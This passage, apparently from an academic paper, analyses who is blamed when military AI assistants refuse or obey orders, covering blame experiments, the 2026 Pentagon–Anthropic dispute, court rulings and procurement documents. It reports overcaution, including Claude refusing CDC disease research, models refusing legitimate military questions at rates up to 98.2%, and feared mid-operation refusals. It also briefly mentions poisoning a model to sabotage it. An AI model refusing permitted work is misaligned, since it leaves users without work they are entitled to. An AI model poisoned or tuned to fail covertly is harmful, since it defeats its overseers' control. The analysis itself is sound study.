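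One reply to Elish is that the nearest human sometimes deserves the blame. Uber's safety driver had been streaming a television show, and the crew at Kunduz ignored a targeting system that was pointing at the right building. Another is that a handful of famous accidents cannot show how common the pattern Elish describes is. Unlike accident histories, experiments can vary who made the decision while holding the harm constant. In military cases, armies also have strong reasons to protect their own people.

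 At Kabul the nearest humans were the analysts and the drone crew, and the military punished none of them.

The responsibility gap is a separate worry that nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias introduced it in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it, and that neither the maker nor the user can fully do so once the machine learns from experience. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that programmers cannot fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does because they cannot predict it, especially if they warned buyers about the weapon's limits. Commanders cannot fairly be blamed either, because they do not control its choice of targets, and punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone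 to be answerable for each death, and concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

Critics reply that a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking the risk. Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought it unfair to commanders once the weapon really chooses its own targets. His objection is weaker for an assistant that drafts a plan for an officer to approve, because the officer can reject the plan, at least if there is time to read it. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, 2016) compares autonomous weapons with engineered structures such as bridges. Engineers build to a tolerated rate of failure, and some failures within that rate may be nobody's fault, but people are still responsible for setting the rate and meeting it. A refusal threshold is partly a tolerated rate of wrongful compliance, so on this view whoever sets it shares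 responsibility for the unlawful orders the AI obeys. A drift toward compliance would make responsibility harder to assign this way, because nobody would have openly chosen the final rate.

The Kabul strike also shows that a responsibility gap can arise without a learning machine. Many people each made a small error that the inspector general considered honest, and together those errors led to a strike that killed a family.

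### "The system did not object"

A commander on trial might say that the assistant could have refused and did not. This could at most support a claim of mistake, that the commander believed the target was lawful partly because the assistant did not refuse. It would not support a defence of superior orders, because the assistant is not the commander's superior. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excuses only if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. Under US military law, an honest mistake is enough for some offences, but for others it must also be reasonable. Courts also judge commanders on what they knew at the time. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him.

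How much a missing refusal should count depends on how often the system refuses. The invented system refuses 90% of unlawful orders and 5% of lawful ones. If it complies with an order that a careful lawyer thinks is as likely to be unlawful as not, the probability that the order is unlawful falls from 50% to about 10%. After the retuning, when the system refuses 70% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones, compliance lowers that probability only to about 23%. The commander sees the same finished plan in both cases. A drift toward compliance therefore weakens the excuse that the system did not refuse, but this won't be apparent unless a court can obtain test results for the version in use that day. Both the 10% and 23% figures are too low if, as is probable, the system judges doubtful orders worst.

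The excuse is even weaker if the system and the commander rely on the same data. An assistant that checked the Minab target only against the military's database would have found it listed as a naval base and raised no objection. A commander under pressure could easily have taken this compliance for a second opinion, although it would only have repeated the database's error.

An actual refusal has the opposite effect. If an assistant refuses a strike and the commander overrides it, there is a record that the commander was warned. The reported database warnings at Minab matter for the same reason. Without them, the commanders could more plausibly say they had no reason to doubt the target.

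### What weak and severe punishment would do

Premise 2 is right about formal responsibility. Law and military custom make the commander responsible, and McKenzie publicly accepted the blame. The premise is much less secure as a claim about personal consequences. No one faced criminal charges over Kunduz or Kabul, no one was officially denied even a promotion over Kabul, and no punishment over Minab had become public by mid-October 2026.

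If a commander cared only about his career, and punishment for an unlawful strike would be nine times as bad for him as the trouble from a wrongful refusal, the threshold formula implies that he would want a threshold of 10% if punishment were certain. If he expected punishment after only one unlawful strike in ten, his expected loss from such a strike would fall to 0.9 times his loss from a wrongful refusal, and he would want a threshold of about 53%. Real commanders also care about civilians, the law and their own consciences, so few would want a threshold that high. But commanders are the people best placed to argue for a lower threshold inside the military, and rare punishment gives them little extra reason to do so when operators complain about refusals.

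If punishment for unlawful or mistaken strikes were severe and likely, commanders would want AI systems with a low threshold for refusal. They might accept too many wrongful refusals to avoid standing trial, much as doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary tests. Blame would then shift thresholds toward refusal, because commanders would ask procurers for systems that refuse more.

A refusal protects a commander only if he heeds it. Each refusal he overrides adds to the evidence against him, so a commander who expects to override many under pressure may prefer a system that never warns him. Such a system would leave prosecutors with less proof if they must show that he knew, but if it is enough that he should have known, asking for fewer warnings could itself count as negligence. Harsher sentences alone could therefore push commanders toward or away from systems that refuse, while a duty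 to find out would make it much harder to gain from a system that does not refuse.

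## Who is blamed when an AI refuses, or might refuse

Premise 3 of the argument from blame is that when a system wrongfully refuses an order, people blame the system or its developer. The main evidence comes from experiments on blame and from the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, and the two don't agree well. In the most relevant experiment, people blamed a human who called off an approved strike more than a machine that did so. In the dispute, officials severely blamed Anthropic, although no published account describes its model refusing an order in combat.

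### A cancelled strike

*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, reports an experiment with a story taken from the 2016 film *Eye in the Sky*. Terrorists are preparing a suicide bombing. A missile could kill them first, but a child is within the blast area. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike. The decision-maker either launches the missile and risks the child's life, or cancels the strike and risks the bombing.

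In the first study, 720 people recruited online each read one of six versions, in which a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI program either launched or cancelled. They said whether the decision was morally wrong, rated how much blame the decision-maker deserved from 0 to 100, and explained both answers in their own words.

Many readers did not treat a machine as a moral decision-maker. They wrote, for instance, that it was "merely programmed" or had no moral compass. The researchers found that 29% of readers took this view of the AI and 51% took it of the drone, and excluded them from the analysis, which left about 500 people. Most of the excluded readers had given the machine little or no blame, so the published scores overstate how much the average person would blame a machine.

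Only 22% of the remaining readers called the decision they read about wrong, but their answers depended on who had made it. When the pilot made the decision, 26% thought cancelling was wrong and 15% thought launching was. When one of the two machines made it, 20% thought cancelling was wrong and 28% thought launching was. The pilot also drew more blame than the machines for cancelling and less for launching. Blame for cancelling minus blame for launching was about 14 points higher for the pilot than for the machines. The drone and the AI program hardly differed.

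These are small effects. The pilot's extra blame for cancelling came to 0.28 standard deviations, so the two groups' scores overlapped heavily.

To test whether people blame the two differently because they expect more of a soldier than of a machine, the researchers ran two further studies in which readers said what the decision-maker ought to do before learning what it did. Support for launching was 83% for the pilot, 83% for the AI and 80% for the drone, so readers expected much the same of all three. In the second study, which compared the pilot with the AI and had 549 participants, the difference in blame appeared again and was slightly larger, at about 19 points.

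Malle and colleagues think people accept different justifications from humans and machines. A pilot who launches is following orders, and a pilot who cancels is defying them. People may see a machine as outside the chain of command, and so excuse it less for obeying and blame it less for disobeying.

Their third study, with 556 people, tried to change how independent each decision-maker seemed. When the story called the drone "autonomous" only once, the difference in blame between drone and pilot was smaller and no longer statistically significant. In another version, the pilot checked with his commanders and received full authority to decide. An ordinary pilot received over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, but a pilot with this authority received only 8.5 points more. Perceived independence is therefore a plausible but uncertain explanation for the differences in blame.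 The comparison between the two pilots narrowly missed statistical significance, and finding no clear difference between a drone and a pilot in a small study doesn't show that people treat them alike.

These results give some support to Premise 3. Most readers wanted the strike to go ahead, and overall they blamed cancelling more than launching, even with a child's life at risk. The public may therefore not sympathize with a machine that blocks an approved strike. If Malle and colleagues are right about the chain of command, a military AI might fare worse than the machines in their first study, because armed forces would present it as a tool under an officer's command.

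But the human drew more blame for cancelling than the machine did, which suggests that an officer who calls off a strike on his own judgment risks more blame than an assistant that blocks one. Blame pushes a developer toward compliance only if its machine draws more blame for refusing than for complying. In the first study, more readers objected to a machine launching than to a machine cancelling, and the researchers describe the blame machines received as equal in the two cases. A developer who cared only about that blame would have little reason to change the refusal threshold.

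The researchers did not set out to test this argument, and their design leaves large gaps. They did not present the strike as an unlawful order, so cancelling it was closer to a wrongful refusal than to a rightful one, and participants never saw a clear case of either. The questions covered only the decision-maker, so participants could not blame the company that built the AI or the commander who relied on it. The researchers also set aside the scores of participants who wrote that a drone is "merely programmed", though these people may well blame whoever programmed it. Participants were paid 35 cents and spent three and a half minutes on a story, which makes them a poor stand-in for an officer whose troops are under fire.

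### Omission bias

Another line of research, on omission bias, would predict little blame for refusals. People tend to judge harm caused by an action more harshly than the same harm caused by a failure to act. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice*, described a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match and knows that one of two salad dressings will cause this. Many readers judged the player more harshly if he recommended that dressing than if he kept quiet while the opponent chose it, though he wanted the same result in both cases.

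Omission bias did not protect the pilot in *AI in the Sky*, though it would protect an AI and its developer if people saw a refusal as a mere failure to act. One likely reason is that an approved order makes launching the expected course, so cancelling looks like a breach of duty. Another is that a refusal is easy to see. *The Omission Effect in Moral Cognition* (DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban, 2011) found that the bias shrank when a person who let harm happen had pressed a button that did nothing, which showed that they had chosen not to help. An AI that prints a refusal on the operator's screen is more like that person than like the tennis player who kept quiet.

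Machines may draw more blame than people for inaction when nobody has given an order. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* with a story about a runaway train in a mine. The train would kill four miners unless a repairman or a repair robot switched it to a side track, where it would kill one. Readers expected the switch more from the robot than from the man, and blamed the robot more if it did nothing. In a follow-up the next year, the group found this difference for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanlike one.

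The mine story supports premise 3 better than the drone story does, but it is less like planning a strike, because it involves no commander or approval and the danger is immediate. Its closest military parallel is missile defence, so people may blame a machine most for refusing there, even though the argument from blame is mainly about attacks.

### The missile question

A hypothetical about defence soured relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The background comes from the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department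 told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

In early December Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, asked Amodei whether Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse if Claude could help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) gives two accounts of his answer. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with the company's view said it had offered an exception for missile defence. An Anthropic spokesman called the first account "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract had allowed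 missile defence.

Michael repeated his account in a court declaration, writing that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company "in real time" to seek an exception to one of its limits. The two accounts could describe the same conversation, because an offer to grant exceptions can sound to the other party like a demand that it ask permission. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

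According to Anthropic, its limits would not have applied in such an attack, but Michael was outraged by what he took the answer to be.

A real operation then made him more worried. On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that used Claude through Anthropic's work with Palantir. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role. According to Albergotti, a senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had expressed concern. The court record doesn't show whether the employee was asking about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job, and Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Amodei later confirmed to the department that the company had no objection.

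Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). He described his fear more fully on a podcast in March, saying that some refusal might happen in the next such operation and leave American forces at risk. He also said a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it ineffective for the military (Fortune, 2026).

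Michael conflated three ways the software could fail. A company might switch off a model during an operation. A model might refuse because of its training, with nobody at the company involved. Or the company might add restrictions to the next version without telling the customer. The courts later treated these dangers very differently.

### The ultimatum

In January Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" term into the department's AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept the term. If it declined, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply goods the country needs, to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions.

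The Pentagon had two main arguments. The first was that Congress makes the law and the military obeys it, so an unelected supplier should not be able to veto military uses by adding its own rules. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), Michael said the department would not let any company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". The second was that officers can't plan around a tool if its maker might dispute their use of it during an operation. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Albergotti. Michael still wanted some safeguards, and told DefenseScoop that the department needed them "tuned for military applications".

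Amodei replied that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He defended the limit on autonomous weapons in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), writing that the most advanced models are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and can't be trusted to show the judgment of professional troops. He defended the limit on surveillance because he was worried about its scale. AI can combine location records, browsing history and social contacts, each harmless alone, into a detailed picture of any American's life, and Anthropic thought existing law had not been written for that. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

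The Pentagon feared that an unreliable model would stop when it should act, while Anthropic feared that a weapon relying on one would attack when it shouldn't. Both fears are reasonable, since the same model can refuse lawful requests and make lethal mistakes.

Anthropic turned down the term on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and accused the company of putting American lives at risk. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Michael called Amodei a liar with a "God complex". On 3 March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and soon ordered its own offices to remove the company's products within 180 days.

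Officials did not always act as if they feared sabotage. Fortune reported that the military kept using Claude in the war against Iran. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation made under a defence procurement law that covers the risk of sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She held that Anthropic did not meet that definition, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, though she noted that the department could choose any supplier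 it liked.

In its ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to its models once they are deployed on the department's systems. The company can't alter them, read what users type or shut them down, so the fear that it could switch Claude off during a battle was unfounded. Claude Gov, the national security version, has a monitor that scores requests for risk, but the monitor can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, which left only its argument that it did not trust Anthropic.

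On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026). That designation rested on a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the company's motives made no difference. He wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion".

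The majority was most concerned about future versions. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer had argued that, without a kill switch, the only remaining danger was that the company might one day train in limits the department couldn't detect, and that the department could deal with this by testing models and choosing which new ones to buy. Katsas replied that the military can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", and that each new version gives Anthropic another chance to shape what Claude will do. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a passage in which the majority wrote that balancing such risks is a job for the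 president and the secretary of war.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate", which the law lists alongside verbs such as "sabotage", as covering only subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. In May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach*.

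The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. The appeals court wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the judges also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, whereas the appeals majority thought it had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term. If Lin is right, much of the blame had little to do with refusals of any kind.

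On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

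### Recorded refusals and imagined ones

The two limits at the centre of the dispute were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, so they could not have made Claude refuse anything. At the May hearing, Katsas asked why the company had not built the limit on lethal autonomous warfare into the model. Anthropic's lawyer answered that this wasn't yet possible, because Claude would need to know whether a human was taking part in the decision. If Anthropic had accepted every term the Pentagon wanted, the refusal threshold of the model used on military systems would not have changed.

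Claude did refuse some government requests, and the best-documented case involved public health work, not combat. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of its prompts. These were probably wrongful refusals, since studying dangerous diseases is the agency's job. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for that work. Lin found no sign in the record that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence, or that it was unhappy with the solution. Government lawyers then brought up the incident repeatedly in the 2026 litigation. They also told the appeals court that Claude had refused certain Pentagon tasks, but press coverage of the hearing doesn't describe those tasks.

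The refusals that happened at the CDC led to a repair and, at the time, little blame. Severe blame came later, for refusals that officials imagined in a missile attack or in the next raid. Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars, while the military punished nobody for the deaths in Kabul. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Pentagon, because a department can drop a supplier with a signature but should investigate before it punishes an officer. The difference in speed and severity is still large, and it favours premise 3, since officials were quick to hold a developer responsible for a loss that had not occurred.

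It is less clear why they blamed the developer. If they had cared mainly about refusals, other suppliers should have been in trouble too. FitzGerald and colleagues found that models from many companies refuse legitimate military questions, and the government conceded that Claude's technology posed no special risk. Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it claimed a right to set limits and defended that claim publicly. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. A developer whose model refused just as often, but whose contract allowed all lawful uses, might not have angered them at all.

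The dispute is therefore weaker evidence for premise 3 than it first appears. It shows that a powerful customer can blame a developer heavily for the prospect of a refusal. But it is a single case that also involved personal and political hostility, and it can't show what would happen if a model wrongfully refused an order and soldiers died. Officials might then blame the developer, the officer who relied on the model, or their own department for buying it.

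An imagined refusal is also hard to answer with evidence. After an actual refusal, investigators can read the request, check whether it was lawful and work out what the delay cost. Nobody can do that for a missile attack that never happened. The closest substitute is testing. The department and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it, and counting the lawful orders it refused would have given some idea of how likely the failure Michael feared was. Lin noted that the government's record contained no discussion of why such testing would fall short. A government lawyer told the appeals court that the department could not be sure, because restrictions trained into a model might show up only in use. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the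 same hearing, which is a fair worry about any company's model.

In her dissent, Henderson also warned that under the majority's reading of the law, the company that replaces Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. It would face that choice even if its own model had never refused an order.

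## How blame could become a setting: the incentives of buyers and developers

Premise 4 of the argument from blame is that whoever sets the refusal threshold gains by raising it. Commanders who expect blame for unlawful strikes should want it lower, so the premise holds only if the people who set the threshold lose less from such strikes than from complaints about refusals. US procurement documents from 2026 offer some support for this. But they also show officials openly pressing suppliers for fewer limits, whereas under the argument the threshold would rise through small changes whose total nobody chooses.

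### Who pays for which error

| | Cost of wrongful compliance | Cost of wrongful refusal | Control over the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Legal responsibility and public criticism, though punishment is rare | Delay or a failed mission | Some: can ask for changes, and staff may edit the system prompt |
| Operator | Possible discipline, as the person nearest the error | Extra work and frustration | Almost none, apart from complaining |
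| Procurer | Little, unless a scandal reaches the department's leaders | Complaints from users and poor usage figures | Large: writes the requirements and picks the supplier |
| Developer | Bad publicity, if the system's part in the strike becomes known | Possible loss of the contract | Large: trains the model |

Buyers and developers have the most control but usually the least to fear from an unlawful strike. Secrecy adds to the imbalance. Anthropic cannot read what users type into its models on the Pentagon's systems, so it depends on error reports from staff who mostly notice refusals.

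The parties are more closely connected than the table shows. Procurers and commanders work for the same department and answer to Hegseth, who has faced political consequences over Minab. A secretary who feared another Minab could tell procurers to buy more cautious systems. Incentives also differ among developers, since a company with a large public following has more to lose from a scandal than one that sells only to armed forces.

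### The threshold that each cost implies

By the threshold formula, *R*/(*C* + *R*), the best threshold depends on what wrongful compliance (*C*) and wrongful refusal (*R*) cost the person deciding.

| Who sets the threshold | *C* | *R* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who bears both costs in full | 9 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Someone who bears a third of *C* | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Someone who bears a third of *C* and twice *R* | 3 | 2 | 0.40 |

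The threshold depends only on how strongly the official feels the consequences of a wrongful refusal relative to those of an unlawful strike. An official who felt both a tenth as strongly would still choose 0.10, so working far from the battlefield does not by itself raise the threshold. It rises when the consequences of refusals are felt more strongly relative to those of unlawful strikes, and doubling the complaints about refusals has the same effect as halving the blame for unlawful strikes.

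In an invented example, a system rates 300 of 10,000 orders as between 10% and 40% likely to be unlawful, and 60 of those 300 are unlawful. At a threshold of 0.10, the system refuses all 300. Raising the threshold to 0.40 makes it carry them all out, which avoids 240 wrongful refusals and adds 60 wrongful compliances. When everyone's losses are counted, the change prevents losses of 240 and causes losses of 540, a net loss of 300. For the official in the last row of the table, it prevents losses of 480 and causes losses of 180, a net gain of 300, so the official could sincerely report that the new setting works better.

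But a high threshold doesn't prove that anyone was sheltered from blame. A person who bears every cost in full but thinks a wrongful compliance is only one and a half times as bad as a wrongful refusal would also choose 0.40. For missile defence, where a refusal could let a missile sink a ship, 0.40 might even be too low. US military law gives soldiers good reason to refuse only when they are almost certain that an order is unlawful, so a system with a threshold of 0.40 would still refuse much more readily than a soldier.

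The comparison with soldiers is imperfect because a machine's refusal can have milder consequences. A soldier who refuses risks a trial, and a unit whose members often refuse may stop functioning. A machine's refusal may cause only a minute's delay while an officer reads and overrides it. If overriding is easy, *R* is small and the best threshold for the machine is well below the soldier's.

### What the Pentagon asked for

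In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum sent to the department's senior leaders on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" language be added to AI contracts within 180 days. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Both demands concern the supplier's rules about use, and neither mentions how often a model refuses.

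The passages on risk and measurement are more directly relevant to the threshold. Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. He was writing about the speed of adoption, but the sentence is close to a public statement that delay is worse than misbehaviour, which in the formula means a large *R* relative to *C*.

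Hegseth then told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how fast it deploys systems, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Decisions about which systems keep their funding would rest mainly on usage and mission effect. Usage would include an unlawful strike plan that a system prepares on request but not a refusal, and an operator who meets several refusals may stop using the system. A measure of mission effect could in principle count the harm from an unlawful strike, but only after someone had found that harm. Hegseth also wanted feedback from operators "within days not years". An operator can report a refusal within days, but the department took eight years to acknowledge killing civilians in the 2018 raid in Iraq.

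The memorandum also leaves little time to look for unlawful behaviour before a model goes into use. Hegseth wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. His other primary criterion was "objectivity", meaning the absence of ideological tuning. A system that carried out every unlawful order could meet both criteria. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to eliminate, and set up a Barrier Removal Board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute.

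All this would give procurers reason to prefer systems that refuse less, but it is weaker evidence that blame explains the preference. Hegseth's stated reasons are a race with rival powers, impatience with bureaucracy and dislike of what he calls "utopian idealism". He could have issued the same orders even if no operator had ever complained. He also issued them openly and under his own name. Officials who adjust thresholds under these orders may never decide how far to move them overall, but they would be following a direction their secretary chose.

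### A contract for "minimal refusal rates"

The most explicit request for fewer refusals comes from a document whose status is disputed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract file, labelled P00003, that the Pentagon released in a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The file expands OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the department, worth up to $200 million over two years. Its deliverables include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates".

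OpenAI and the Department of War both deny that the phrase is in their contract. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company had never agreed to it. He said the department proposed the wording in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Jacob Bliss, a department spokesperson, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". His denial is narrower, since it would still be true if an earlier contract had contained the phrase.

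Some of the evidence casts doubt on these denials. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and the Pentagon marked none of the files it released as drafts. A separate document that both parties signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the released file was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation within hours, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. The lawyer later said that the file was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. The next version of the agreement, signed on 27 February to cover classified networks, has the same heading about mission models, but the Pentagon blacked out everything beneath it.

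The denials may still be true. An agency can easily release the wrong file, and a draft and a final text could both have carried the label P00003. The dispute matters less for premise 4 than it seems to, because Evans himself said the department had proposed the wording. Someone on the buying side wanted minimal refusals and wrote this down without distinguishing lawful requests from unlawful ones. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the phrase probably meant few safeguards or none. The drafter may have assumed that every request from a US officer would be lawful, and so meant something milder.

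OpenAI's reaction suggests that a developer can also lose by refusing less. Otherwise, the company would have had no reason to strike out the phrase or deny it so firmly. Protesters had displayed mock killer robots in front of the US Capitol in March over its Pentagon contract, so the company had evidence that a reputation for obedience could hurt it. But removing a phrase from a contract doesn't change a model. Evans's denial was about the contract's wording, and OpenAI could have tuned its mission models to refuse very little without any clause requiring it.

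### A ban on refusals that did not last

Outside the Pentagon, the pressure on AI systems not to refuse eased during 2026. In March GSA proposed that AI systems "must not refuse" on the basis of a supplier's discretionary policies. According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the proposal would have affected filters and other guardrails that act while a model is answering and go beyond what the law requires.

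Contractors objected to the earlier draft as a whole. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the June version dropped both the ban on refusals and the government's licence to use the system for any lawful purpose. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June licence covered only the work described in the contract and the features that the supplier sells commercially. An agency that bought a commercial model on those terms would presumably also have received the model's usual refusals.

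GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) gives 19 October as the effective date and does not mention that the ban on refusals has returned. Suppliers must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users ask for factual information. The government may test the models for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend them at any time. The clause also overrides conflicting terms in a supplier's own policies (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026).

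These powers leave room for informal pressure. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), thinks an official could still use the language on objectivity to "force the hand of a vendor", though less easily than under the drafts.

This episode counts against any simple version of premise 4, because a buyer asked for fewer refusals, suppliers resisted, and the buyer gave way. But the suppliers objected mainly to the clause's scope, the unlimited licence and the ban on foreign components, rather than to losing a machine's ability to refuse an unlawful order. They were able to object because GSA published its drafts and invited comments. The department and OpenAI negotiated P00003 in private, and outsiders learned of the phrase about refusal rates only through a lawsuit.

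### The presidential memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, sets policy on AI for the military and the intelligence agencies. Like Hegseth's strategy, it never mentions refusals. Its main requirement is that no supplier should be able to prevent the use of a system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end their contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although an agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year.

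It is unclear whether a refusal trained into a model would fall under these rules. Once the model runs on government computers, its developer may have no further power over it, so the company is not obviously preventing anything when the model refuses. An official could argue that such a model is unreliable, since the memorandum defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure". But the memorandum also requires AI systems to operate in accordance with the law and forbids unlawful surveillance. As the memorandum is worded, a company that repeatedly supplied tools for unlawful surveillance could lose its contracts, as could a company with a kill switch.

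The memorandum divides responsibility much as the argument from blame assumes. It holds commanders, directors and heads of agencies accountable for obeying the rules on surveillance, free speech and civil liberties, while the penalty for a company is losing the government's business. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz, 2026), Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, describes contract termination as the backstop that gives the government leverage over companies it can't replace. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, approves of keeping humans accountable and sees more continuity than change from the Biden directive that the memorandum replaced.

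Horowitz's point makes it less likely that officials divided responsibility this way to push models toward obedience. Experts from both parties have long wanted people to remain responsible for what military AI does, and few would prefer a rule that let an officer blame the machine. The incentive may be a side effect of a sound principle. If the law always holds the officer responsible for an unlawful order, the supplier has less to fear from a model that carries it out.

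The rule on modifications could counter a drift toward compliance, because a supplier would need the government's approval to make its model refuse less, just as it would to make the model refuse more. How well this works depends on who gives the approval. A procurer who hears mainly about refusals would probably welcome a change that reduced them and question one that increased them. The memorandum also gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. If those methods include tests with unlawful orders, they could affect the refusal threshold more than any of the memorandum's demands on suppliers.

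### What the tests reward

The most detailed public test of wrongful refusal comes from FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, a company whose military models look more attractive if ordinary ones refuse too much. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate on the veterans' 221 questions, at 98.2%. The researchers separately counted deflections, in which a model changes the subject or replies in useless generalities, and these reached 21.3% for one model.

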